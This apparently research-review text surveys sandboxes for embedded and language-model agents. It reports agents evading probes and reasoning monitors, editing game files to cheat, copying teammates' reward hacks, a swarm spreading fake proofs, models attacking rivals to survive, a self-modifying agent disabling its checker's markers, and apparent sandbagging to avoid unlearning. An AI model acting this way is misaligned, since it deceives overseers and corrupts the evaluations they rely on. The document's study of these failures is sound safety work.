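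A probe can predict an agent's actions from an internal state that has little influence on them. In one nearly empty level, the network followed an edited plan for the four steps in which researchers kept making the edit, then switched to a simpler route. A reader in Pepper's game would face the same problem if an agent could change its plan after being read.

The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* describes a small experiment on whether one agent's activations contain information about another's intentions. Two agents start at the bottom of a grid and must reach different goals through three narrow corridors. They lose points if they collide. Neither knows the other's goal, so each must infer it from the other's movements. The experiment used a probe on one agent's activations to predict which corridor its partner would take. The probe's F1 score was 0.344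 at the start, about what guessing would give, and 0.903 by the fifth step.

When the experimenter edited the activations to suggest a different corridor, the probability of the agent's next move changed slightly, but its longer-run behavior didn't change. Both agents also used the same network, so the probe may have detected something they shared rather than what one had inferred from watching the other. The experimenter acknowledged this and planned to train the agents separately.

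A larger study, *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), analyzed two training runs of a large language model that played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and often betray one another. The researchers fed transcripts of the games to a different model, Gemma 3, and examined Gemma 3's activations rather than those of the model that played. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, to see what the transcripts contained.

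When the researchers grouped related features, 26 of the 29 groups (90%) significantly helped a language model tell early training excerpts from late ones. Single features did so in 45% of cases. One feature that failed this test appeared to mark agents that proposed pacts with powers they planned to attack, the kind of behavior a reader in Pepper's game would most want to catch. People found the groups harder to use than the model did, and their accuracy improved with 7 of the 12 groups tested.

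The features were useful for monitoring. In one of the two runs, the model never learned to use the command that ends a phase of the game. Starting in the sixth batch of training, the features differed between the runs, while the rewards did not differ until the ninth. In the successful run, the model earned a small reward for each message and began sending duplicates. It then began writing duplicate diary entries too, though these earned no reward.

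### Looking cooperative and then defecting

The Sokoban and corridor experiments did not reward the network based on a probe's readings. Pepper's game would, so the readings could become less reliable as agents train. Suppose a reader correctly classifies 90% of both cooperators and defectors, so that cooperating earns 2.7 points on average. If training then finds a way of defecting that the reader misclassifies as cooperation half the time, that strategy earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3 points, and training will favor it. The reader still correctly classifies 90% of the agents that really cooperate, so a test on honest agents would not reveal the problem.

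Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this. If each player can always switch to a program that makes a different move but looks the same to the opponent, then seeing each other's programs makes no difference, and the only stable outcomes are those of the original game. The theorem covers players who don't choose their programs at random. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who is cooperating could switch to a lookalike that defects, and the opponent would keep cooperating. The player would get 5 points instead of 3, so mutual cooperation can't be stable.

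Such lookalikes are quite possible with a probe, which measures one pattern among thousands of numbers. The corridor experiment suggests that an agent's choices can depend mostly on other patterns, even when the agent has no reason to hide anything.

Agents that read each other imperfectly can still cooperate if they can't fool each other at will. Duclaux and colleagues studied eight programs, none of which could learn to imitate another, and varied how much of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity a signal removed. The programs cooperated only if they were sufficiently confident that they faced a suitable partner. When they required 80% confidence, a signal that removed 47% of the uncertainty always led to mutual defection, and one that removed 48% led to full cooperation. The jump is probably so sharp because there were so few programs and each followed an all-or-nothing rule.

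Training experiments suggest that the worry is realistic. In REALab, an agent trained against a tampering detector learned to move the blocks in a way the detector missed. That detector monitored behavior, but researchers have recently also penalized language models when a probe on their activations or a monitor of their written reasoning detected misconduct. Depending on the monitor and the strength of the penalty, some models stopped misbehaving, while others continued and learned not to set off the monitor. Simple probes that judge a response word by word have generally been easier to evade than monitors that consider the whole response.

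Even when agents show their internal states honestly, this openness could help them collude. Duclaux and colleagues use mutual cooperation as a model of collusion, because developers increasingly ask AI systems to check each other's work. If agents learn to read one another and people can't read them, the game may train them to cooperate against their overseers. This is a good reason to let people see everything an agent's opponents see.

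### Catching a false display

A designer would need to know what each agent did. In a single prisoner's dilemma this is easy, since the move comes right after the reading. The game should record the reading and the move, and report the reader's errors separately for cooperators and defectors. If defectors become harder to spot as training goes on, the agents are probably learning to mislead. This method won't work for a betrayal that comes many steps later or happens where nobody is looking.

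The designer could also edit the displayed state, as Taufeeque and colleagues did. If an agent shows "cooperate" and still makes the same move after the designer changes the display to "defect", the display isn't controlling the move. But the Sokoban network often failed this kind of test even though it had no incentive to deceive. The game therefore needs a control agent that learns the same task with no reader present, to measure how often displays and actions fail to match without that incentive.

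As another check, the designer could train a second probe on the agents' activations and actual moves, and never let it affect anyone's score. If this probe predicts defection when the game's own reader predicts cooperation, the agent still represents its real intention somewhere the reader doesn't measure. A negative result would be less informative, because the intention might be in a form that no simple probe can find. The designer would also have to avoid using this probe to choose between agents, since that would put it under the same pressure as the game's reader.

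It would help to switch the reader off in some rounds without telling the agents, and compare how they behave with it on and off. A capable agent might recognize those rounds and not say so, though the small networks in these experiments probably couldn't.

It might be better to design the game so that a false display is impossible. In Botworld's Precommitment game, Omega can trust what it reads because the registers it checks contain the code that Rob is about to run. A designer could do something similar with a neural network by computing every move solely from a small set of values that opponents can read. Whatever the rest of the network computed, the agent couldn't show "cooperate" and then defect. This would suit a game with a single move. In a longer task, the agent would have to revise its plans, and an opponent would learn of each change only when it reached the visible values.

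## What have sandboxes for language-model agents revealed?

Language-model agents in sandboxes have edited game files to win, copied cheats from their teammates and disabled a check on their own code. How often they did so varied widely. In one experiment, one sentence about how the grading worked seems to have raised the cheating rate from about 6% to 44%, and one recent model never cheated. Most of these results describe a particular model with a particular prompt, and broader conclusions require careful controls.

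These agents are only partly embedded. Their files, notes, tools and tests are inside the sandbox, often along with other agents, but the model's weights usually are not. Since the weights don't change, these agents usually learn nothing from their scores, unlike REALab's reward-seeking agent.

If a language-model agent cheats in a sandbox, the model may have a general disposition to cheat, which should show up across many tasks and wordings. But the prompt may also have suggested that cheating was acceptable, or the environment may have a flaw, such as a task with no honest solution. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to change the model, the prompt or the environment while keeping the other two the same.

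### Cheating at tic-tac-toe and chess

In a two-week research project, Gerson and Aditya gave agents a game they were almost certain to lose. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro played tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board, where four in a row wins, against a program that plays perfectly. The models typed their moves as commands on a computer and could edit the text file that stored the board. Gerson and Aditya based the design on a demonstration by Palisade Research in which a model hacked its environment to beat a chess engine, and they also tested a chess version.

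The agent gained 10 points for a win and lost 1 for a draw or loss. It could also trade points for hints about the best move, at a rate that the researchers varied. At 7 points per hint, for example, a win with one hint would earn 3 points. The hints gave the agent an alternative to cheating. The researchers ran the game 20 times at each rate and recorded whether the agent first took a hint or first tried to cheat.

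As the price of hints rose, all three models used fewer of them and cheated more, roughly linearly. At a price of 11, where winning with a hint is no better than losing, the models almost never bought one. In both games, Gemini 3 Pro cheated most readily and GPT-5 least. Three weaker models, o3-mini and two versions of GPT-OSS, often bought hints even at 11, so the researchers didn't study them further.

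Without hints, each model cheated either almost always or almost never. Adding hints made the test more informative because it showed that the models were weighing something against points. An agent that cared only about its score would always cheat and never give up points for a hint. The researchers don't know what the other factor was, but an implicit bias against cheating is one possibility.

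The hints may also have been less useful than they seemed. Gerson and Aditya say that the first player can always win this version of the game, and in GPT-5's reasoning the opponent moves first. If both are right, even an agent with perfect hints could not have beaten a perfect opponent. The agents were unlikely to find this out, because each run ended as soon as the agent bought a hint.

### Tracing a decision by resampling

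OpenAI and Google don't release the weights of these models, so the researchers couldn't look inside them. Instead, they took a finished run and let the model continue from just before a certain action, 20 times. Then they did the same from just after the action. If m is 1 when the agent buys a hint and 0 when it cheats, the effect of action Aᵢ is

E[m | A₀, …, Aᵢ] − E[m | A₀, …, Aᵢ₋₁].

Suppose the agent buys a hint in 10 of 20 continuations that start before an action and in 16 of 20 that start after it. The estimated effect of the action is then to raise the probability of buying a hint by 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. With so few continuations, chance can easily shift this estimate by about 0.15.

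The choice that most affected o3's later behavior came early in the run. Trying to read the opponent's source code made o3 more likely to cheat later, while going straight to a practice game made it more likely to buy a hint. This pattern appeared in all four runs that the researchers resampled. The result is strange because the researchers had compiled the opponent's code, so o3 got only an error message and can't have cheated because of anything in the code. The attempt may have been a sign of a plan to maximize points by any means, but this is only a hypothesis.

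GPT-5 showed no such pattern. In one run, the decisive action appeared to be importing the hint program directly, which avoided the fee. When the researchers resampled that step 20 times, GPT-5 never imported the program directly again. A large effect in a single run can therefore come from one unlikely choice and be weak evidence of how the model usually decides.

The practice game gave clearer evidence. Both o3 and GPT-5 bought more hints and cheated more after losing it than after winning. When the researchers merely told the models how a practice game had gone, the effect mostly disappeared for o3 and weakened for GPT-5. So an experimenter who tests a belief's effects by writing the belief into the prompt may miss an effect that real experience would produce.

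The researchers took one point after a lost practice game and ran GPT-5 from there 200 times. GPT-5 cheated in 43 of these runs, and in at least ten of those 43, the summary of its reasoning included ethical concerns. Several of the same summaries also included the point that nothing explicitly forbade the trick. The prompt contained an instruction to set a record but no rule against editing files. The experiments establish that price, a real defeat and (for o3) an early attempt to snoop all affect cheating, but they don't establish a motive, and Gerson and Aditya don't claim one.

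### Copying a teammate's cheat

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, removed that ambiguity by ending every prompt with a rule against bypassing tests or writing code for specific test inputs. The study consists of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. Vaid preregistered the design and predictions of each experiment.

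The agents solved programming problems in which one visible test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway, or stop and report the faulty test. A cheating agent wrote code that gave the wrong answer to pass the test. In team experiments, each agent could open a shared record of its teammates' earlier code, usually labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

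Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Only 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone, but 33% cheated in the first round of the team experiment, before the record contained anything. Vaid traced most of the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. The prompt still forbade what the agents did. When agents working alone received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record but did not receive the sentence.

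Once a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the record, nearly every agent who saw it cheated as well. These figures for gpt-5.6-luna come from several separate experiments:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, plus a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged (and nearly always rejected) | 34% |
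| An unlabeled cheat, plus a teammate's warning in the chat | 20% |
| An accepted cheat, plus the same warning | 82% |

An accepted cheat gives an agent both permission and a method. Permission clearly matters, because when Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed only its label, the odds of copying it were 22 times as high under "accepted" as under the other labels. But in some of these experiments most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", which permission does not easily explain. The method may explain it, since every correct solution had failed and the record showed the agents code that passed.

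Vaid also looked for signs of permission inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, with a probe trained to recognize statements that cheating was allowed. On a scale where 0 means working alone and 1 means being told that cheating is fine, the accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the unlabeled one 0.35. The two confidence intervals overlap, so this result adds only a little evidence.

The other models differed widely. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Since the prompts and problems were the same, this suggests that the models themselves differ, though the difference may not hold in other settings. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

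An agent's earlier experience also affected how often it cheated. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of the others. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect depended on the conversation itself and did not carry over through the notes.

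### Spread through a swarm

Vaid tested how far cheating would spread from one agent by building 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On a second problem, no agents cheated, although it accounted for a third of the agents in the networks. How far a cheat spreads therefore depends heavily on the task, but two problems are too few to show which difference between them mattered.

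Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, whereas a swarm of 100 agents at Google DeepMind produced its own. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one agent, working on mathematical proofs, found that the proof checker let it redefine the symbols in a theorem. This made an unproven conjecture trivially true without changing its text. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fake proofs.

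In one run, according to the technology site tbreak, the swarm solved 37 problems honestly, then submitted fake proofs for the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents protested, for example by auditing the fake proofs and warning others, but they had no tools to stop the spread. The environment was seriously flawed, because the checker accepted false proofs and the library then distributed them, but most of the agents still didn't cheat.

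Influence is hard to measure in such incidents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which agents shared exploits on a message board. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the board may have influenced its readers less than it appears. Vaid's team experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decided which agents saw a cheat.

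### Agents that can run out of energy

Embedded agents can also lose the resources they run on. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested whether agents would try to stay alive if nobody told them to. The agents live on a 30-by-30 grid based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of agents that compete for resources. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and disappears when it runs out. Agents can collect energy, share it, reproduce, send messages, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. Each one remembers only the notes from its last three steps.

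In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no more to collect. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

The researchers then added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 50%. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's original attacks may have reflected a genuine survival instinct, because they became rarer when the model took the situation for a game. But the result fits at least as well with a model that acts out whatever story the prompt sets up, and a survival instinct that one sentence can mostly suppress would be weak.

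The samples are also very small. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition, so GPT-4o probably went from five attacks to one. If the sentence had made no difference, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time.

The prompt contained no explicit goal, but it made survival the obvious one. Agents were told that they would die without energy and that they could "attack and kill" others to get it, and they received regular reports of their energy, age and descendants. As a control, the researchers tried milder wordings, such as "attack" alone, and saw similar behavior. This shows that the word "kill" wasn't responsible, but the other hints were still in the prompt.

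A second test gave the agents 20 steps to fetch a treasure in the north. In one condition the route was safe, and in the other it crossed a poison zone that the prompt described as deadly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied every time on the safe route but in only a third of trials with poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time in both conditions.

The models that refused may have been protecting themselves, or they may have refused because dying would stop them from delivering the treasure. Even the models with perfect compliance moved only about 7 squares north through the poison, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe route, perhaps because the poison killed them on the way. A designer could separate the two explanations for refusing by letting the agent finish the task before it dies.

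### Storage as a stand-in for survival

In the grid world, an agent's death had no effect on the model behind it. In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) instead let an agent's actions determine what its next version learned. Their agent, based on the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B, explored a simulated network of Linux machines, listed ways to free up storage and wrote code to carry them out. The researchers then trained the next version on records of the runs that freed space.

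Three lineages of 13 versions each differed in the data they learned from. In separate tests after training, the share of available space freed rose from 3.1% to 16.6% in the lineage that kept all its data, and from 3.4% to 9.0% in the one that kept only its three most recent sets of data. In the third lineage, which learned from its three best sets, the share rose from 4.3% to 11.6% by the tenth version, then fell to 5.7%.

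These results show that a model can improve at a task by learning from its own successful attempts. The paper's larger claim is that survival replaces reward here, which would make reward hacking unstable because an agent that cheats uses up the resource it needs. The experiment didn't test this, because the system prompt told the model that its goal was to free space for backups, and no lineage could die. The researchers trained a thirteenth version of the third lineage even though the twelfth freed little more than half as much space as the eleventh.

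Free storage was therefore a measured score like any other. An agent that could fake the measurement would have had its records kept and would have learned from them. Dodgson and colleagues report no test in which an agent could do this. They have also proposed, but not yet implemented, replacing storage with money that an agent could spend on computing power and updating the model almost continuously as the agent acts.

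Unexpectedly, the models increasingly wrote code that failed at first and worked after correction. In the first lineage, the share of code that eventually ran rose from 21% to 85%, while the share that ran the first time fell to zero. Dodgson and colleagues believe the models had learned to fail on purpose to get useful error messages and extra attempts.

A simpler explanation may be how the researchers assigned credit. They gave equal credit to every step of a successful run, including the failed attempts. A run with two failures and a correction therefore added more training examples than a run that worked immediately, and many of those examples showed code that fails. Training would then favor failing first even if this didn't benefit the agent. The researchers could test this explanation by training another lineage on only the final, working code from each run.

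### Rewriting the scaffold

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an agent edits its own scaffold, the code that gives it its tools and instructions, while the underlying model stays the same. The system is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test. It also differs from Digital Red Queen, where a language model rewrote programs that had no effect on the model itself.

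The process starts with one simple coding agent and repeats these steps:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The model examines that agent's test logs and proposes an improvement.
3. The agent edits a copy of its own code to make the change.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming problems, and archives it if it can still edit code.

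The agent can't change the archive or the rule for picking agents. After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test based on real software projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. On a second test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Agents improved less when the original agent made all the edits or when the system kept only the latest version.

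Much of this gain seems real. With a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19.0% of SWE-bench problems and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The best agent from SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it probably would not have done if it had only learned to fool SWE-bench. The changes were ordinary improvements, such as editing part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, or trying several solutions and picking the best.

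The interference happened in a side experiment. Claude sometimes wrote out a made-up tool call and results instead of using the tool, and Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 150 rounds to fix this. The agent's code added markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If those markers appeared in Claude's own text, the checker flagged it as an imitated tool call.

One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications, even though Claude still made up tool calls. Despite an instruction not to change the markers that the checker used to detect made-up calls, the agent had replaced them with another format, so the checker missed those calls. A different agent scored 1.67 with honest improvements.

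It isn't clear that the agent meant to fool the checker. A comment in its new code describes the change as a switch to a more structured format, which programmers often make for good reasons. The change could have been routine tidying that happened to stop the checker from working and so earned a high score. But Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and they found that such hacking was more frequent when the functions were visible. That suggests some agents used what they knew about the checker, although the paper gives no rates.

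The environment was flawed because the check depended on code that the agent could edit. For this reason, *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) recommends keeping grading scripts and logs outside the agent's sandbox.

### How common is tampering in self-improving agents?

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) used a language model to examine the published code changes from several self-improving systems. The model flagged at least one problem in 63.1% of rounds for the Darwin Gödel Machine, 73.6% for HyperAgents, a newer system, and 18.3% for AFlow, which searches for better workflows.

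These figures are hard to interpret because the auditor makes mistakes. To measure its accuracy, Wang and colleagues planted known examples of tampering and matching harmless edits in real code changes. The auditor found 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. A round can contain many edits, which makes a false alarm more likely. If each of ten harmless edits had an independent 6.3% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.937¹⁰, or about 48%. The researchers checked a sample of the findings by hand, which reduces the uncertainty, but the true rates could still be well below the reported ones.

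The category is also broad, covering faked scores, incomplete records and results attributed to the wrong source, regardless of intent or whether the change helped the agent. Many of the findings may therefore result from careless programming, which would also explain why Zhang and colleagues reported no evidence of malicious behavior in the same system.

Carelessness can still do lasting damage when agents inherit code. The final best agents carried an average of 3.5 flagged changes in the Darwin Gödel Machine and 5.2 in HyperAgents, and some dated from the first ten rounds. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes how an attacker could exploit this inheritance by poisoning test problems, which could lead a self-modifying agent to build itself a tool that writes insecure code on later tasks. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), which presents a successor to the Darwin Gödel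 Machine, acknowledges that bad edits can persist in later generations. Its experiments ran in isolated containers without network access, but they included no dedicated safety audit of the resulting agents.

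## What must the builder of a sandbox decide?

The builder of a sandbox for embedded agents must decide early how much of the agent to put inside it. An agent whose whole program is inside the world is open to every kind of interference, but it has to be tiny. A neural network of any useful size has to run outside, where the world can affect only the parts the builder connects to it. The builder also has to choose the world's physics, decide who can change the score, check that the task is solvable, find agents to test, and tell real effects from accidents. There is no standard guide to these choices, and the most useful advice comes from researchers who describe what went wrong in their own worlds.

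### How much of the agent to put inside

Core War and Botworld keep almost all of an agent's program in the world, where other programs can reach it. The researcher therefore doesn't have to guess in advance which kinds of interference will matter.

The drawback is that agents have to be very small. Even a small neural network with 10,000 weights, stored one per cell, doesn't fit in Core War's usual 8,000 cells. It would fit in a larger memory, but each move would take at least 10,000 steps, because the network has to use every weight at least once and a process executes one instruction per step. A simple bomber covers the standard memory in 2,400 steps. In a battle of 80,000 steps, the limit that Kumar and colleagues set, the network could make at most eight moves.

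A designer could let the network run 10,000 instructions for each step of the world, as a fast enough processor would in Botworld. That fixes the timing, but it makes thinking 10,000 times as fast as acting. A network with 10,000 weights is also very small compared with the one that learned Sokoban, which had 1.29 million parameters, or with language models, which have billions.

For this reason, designers usually run trained networks outside the world and expose only selected internal states. *JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) simulates a world where agents controlled by neural networks gather energy, reproduce and program robots. Nothing in the world can alter an agent's network during its life. But each agent carries a message that only other agents can write, and its network receives that message as input along with its other observations. The robots are much more exposed, because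 a robot's program is a short list of numbers that changes with any message from an agent or another robot. The game that Pepper suggested would also expose selected states, but opponents would mainly read them rather than change them.

The builder's choices determine which dangers a researcher can find. Researchers could use JaxLife to study how agents respond to misleading messages, but not what agents would do if a neighbor could edit their weights.

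In sandboxes for language-model agents, the environment can usually affect only the agent's files and scaffold. This design takes the least work to set up because working agents already keep their notes and tools in files, and it resembles the way companies use agents.

A sandbox can expose too much, because a world may be impossible to compute if its agents can observe each other's workings. Miles gives the example of two agents with one sensor each, where each sensor returns whatever the other returns, so the rules don't determine what either returns. Limits on the computing power of sensors and brains would rule out such worlds. Miles also found it hard to model agents in finer detail without giving up the standard learning methods or making the model too complicated to analyze.

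A builder who has exposed too much will probably notice that most agents break before they do anything interesting. Exposing too little is harder to notice, because the builder tends to fill the gap with special rules. For example, Miles imagined a tinkerer who cuts a robot's brain in half. The model could only represent this awkwardly, by having the physics delete the robot and create two new ones that share some of its parameters.

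### Reach, speed and the price of thinking

The sandbox's physics determines whether careful reasoning can ever help an agent. In Core War it rarely does, because programs can attack from far away. Shortening their range probably makes reasoning more useful only if copying is also slow or energy is scarce.

A designer can also make thinking use energy. Suppose each instruction in Core War used one unit. Finding the bomber takes about 3,000 steps on average, so an agent should look for it only if it expects to gain more than 3,000 units by finding it. If instructions use no energy and nothing is urgent, an agent has no reason to stop calculating, and researchers can't test how it copes with limited resources. *Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents* suggests that energy could also determine how many turns each program gets, which would be one way to give Omega its head start.

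In JaxLife, agents use energy to act but not to think. The energy an action needs depends on the ground where the agent stands, and older agents need more energy to survive. All the agents have networks of the same size, which run outside the simulated world, so a hard decision uses no more energy than an easy one. The robots use no energy and act several times for each action by an agent, because Lu and colleagues wanted them to have the advantages of machines.

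Settings that seem minor, such as the number of agents, can determine whether large-scale patterns appear. Lu and colleagues saw none with 32 agents. With 128, the agents created diagonal strips of fertile ground and traveled along them. With 256, they exhausted their main source of food, and their energy use rose and fell sharply.

*REALab* describes a similar problem with distance. Its agents could complete their tasks without noticing that the register blocks could move. When the blocks were too far from the apples, the agents never discovered tampering, so the researchers had to adjust the distance. Roughly, if tampering takes one particular sequence of five moves, an agent that picks randomly among four moves at each step will succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. With ten moves, it will succeed about once in a million.

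A designer who adjusts the physics until a behavior appears has partly chosen the result. REALab's tampering rates therefore don't estimate how often agents would tamper elsewhere, although comparing two agents in the same room is still fair. It would help to report results for a range of settings, as the researchers did in the tic-tac-toe experiment when they varied the penalty for hints.

### Where to keep the score

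If an agent can edit the code that judges it, a high score may mean very little. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) shows one way to limit what an agent can edit. The agent, adapted from the Darwin Gödel Machine's, repeatedly rewrites itself. It may change anything in its own repository, including its instructions, its tools and the code that organizes its work. The loop that connects the language model to those tools runs in a separate program, which the agent can call but not edit. That program also fixes the choice of model and the limits on its use, and it records what the agent does. Later agents can read these records but can't change them.

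The agent edits a copy of its code rather than the code it is running, and the copy becomes the next agent. A mistake therefore can't disable the agent halfway through a repair, whereas an illegal instruction in Botworld would. This makes the experiments much easier to run, but it prevents them from showing what happens when an agent damages itself while it is thinking.

The agents had no score to tamper with during the search, because they saw no test problems or results and learned only from the records of earlier rewriting. Yang and colleagues tested them after the search had ended. With a DeepSeek model, the original agent solved 81.7% of 120 software problems, and both final agents from the DeepSeek search solved 86.7%, or six more problems. But without a score, nothing filters out bad changes, and one of these two agents did slightly worse than the original on a second set of problems.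 Protecting the records from editing also has a limit, because they include the agent's own reasoning, which can be misleading from the start.

Keeping the grader outside the sandbox doesn't help if it accepts reports from inside without checking them. Grading a program usually requires running it, and the program may then interfere with its own test. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) separates running the program from judging it. In one task, an agent has to extend a small scripting language so that a certain command picks out every second letter of "abcdef". The system runs the command in an environment that contains the agent's program, and a component outside that environment compares the output with the correct answer, "ace". The answer never enters the environment, so the program can't find it there.

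Their system also runs each test, or group of related tests, in a fresh environment. In one existing task, an agent had to write a program that works in both Python and C. The tests ran the two halves one after the other in the same place, so the Python half could replace the C half with a file that printed the expected answer. Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of 202 existing tasks to their design at a median cost of about $10 per task, and the new grades matched the old ones in 98.7% of attempts. This protection is therefore fairly cheap, at least where a grader can check a program's output.

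For agents that use tools, the builder must also choose what to grade. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) points out that some benchmarks check the state an agent leaves behind, while others grade the tool call. MedAgentBench, for instance, grades an update to a record by the request the agent sent and never reads the record. Checking the final state seems better for embedded agents, since something else in the world may have changed the record in the meantime.

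A researcher who wants to study tampering needs a score that the agent can reach, in addition to the true reward. REALab has both, with feedback in the registers and the true reward outside them. But each register, a pair of blocks, holds only a single number, which rules out methods where the agent and its supervisor exchange a lot of information. Even the value-advice agents had to bypass the registers to send the supervisor their view of the room.

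The blocks also allow only simple tampering. An agent can change the current reading or shift all later readings by the same amount, but it can't permanently raise the feedback for one action. Such corruption could defeat decoupled approval, but it could hardly have occurred in the environment where the method got its good results. *REALab* suggests that visual displays could serve as registers with more capacity. The displays would also need to permit richer tampering for the extra capacity to make much difference.

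### Whether an agent can solve the task from inside

An agent may fail because it is weak or because the world doesn't give it the information it needs. The builder can check for the second problem most directly by writing a program that wins. Soares's script for the Precommitment game proved that a robot could win, but not that it could learn the rules from inside the game. A better check would be a program that starts without knowing which game it is in and finds out by looking around.

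*REALab* describes a similar precaution for agents that learn. The agent's designer knows a class of tasks, but the agent can find out which one it faces only from feedback, so the designer can't build the answer into the agent.

With language models, the missing information is often about what the user wants. In *how to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya re-examined a test in which models appeared to fail on purpose. The model had to answer arithmetic questions and could read a file with a warning that any model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would have some of its abilities removed by "unlearning". DeepSeek R1 could score nearly 100%, but it scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs, as if to protect itself.

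The prompt also told the model that the researchers wanted to see whether it could be deployed. R1's written reasoning suggested that it took this as a request for a low score. After Gerson and Aditya changed the wording, R1 scored low in only 4.2% of runs. For OpenAI's o3, the rate fell from 31.6% to zero.

Gerson and Aditya's conclusion that confusion fully explains the low scores seems slightly too strong. In one version of the new wording, the warning appeared under a heading with an instruction to ignore it. In another, the warning was in a list of past changes, with a note that the developers had removed it from the main text so that models wouldn't see it. These changes make the request clearer, but they also make the threat easier to dismiss. A cleaner test would leave the warning in place and add one sentence asking the model to get as many answers right as it can.

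They also advise against giving a model both a bad action and a reason for taking it. In one of their worlds, a model had to describe every file in a folder. It found a note, supposedly from an earlier copy of itself, with instructions to leave a certain file out of its report to avoid retraining. A model that leaves the file out may be trying to avoid retraining, or it may just be following the note.

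Sometimes an agent solves the task but the grader rejects the solution. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found that 16 of 150 failures, or about 11%, were grading errors. In five of these cases, the grader compared the text of the answer too literally. A builder should probably read some of the failures before deciding that a task is too hard.

### Where the agents come from

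Handwritten agents are the easiest to understand, but they can't surprise their authors very much and they take a lot of work to write. Botworld's language was so awkward that version 1.1 came with a small helper language, described in *Exploring Botworld*, which lets programmers refer to registers by name.

Such programs are useful for finding out what is possible in a world. Lu and colleagues wrote JaxLife robots that patrol a line, carry agents around or make land more fertile. They also arranged a row of robots to run Rule 110, a simple rule for updating rows of zeros and ones that can in principle perform any computation. An infinitely large JaxLife could therefore run any program. The evolved agents used robots to help maintain their strips of fertile land, but Lu and colleagues don't report the agents building anything like a computer.

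A computer can also search for agents, if the world runs fast enough to test a great many of them. Most random changes to a Core War program break it, and earlier attempts to evolve warriors mostly succeeded only in small memories. Kumar and colleagues used a language model to suggest changes because it can already write code that roughly resembles a working program. But search tends to find programs that suit the opponents used in testing, or that exploit mistakes in the simulator.

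Search can be cheap. Yang and colleagues spent $6.52 on their search with GPT models and $4.03 on their search with DeepSeek. Searches that tested every new version on ten problems cost between $7.53 and $12.35.

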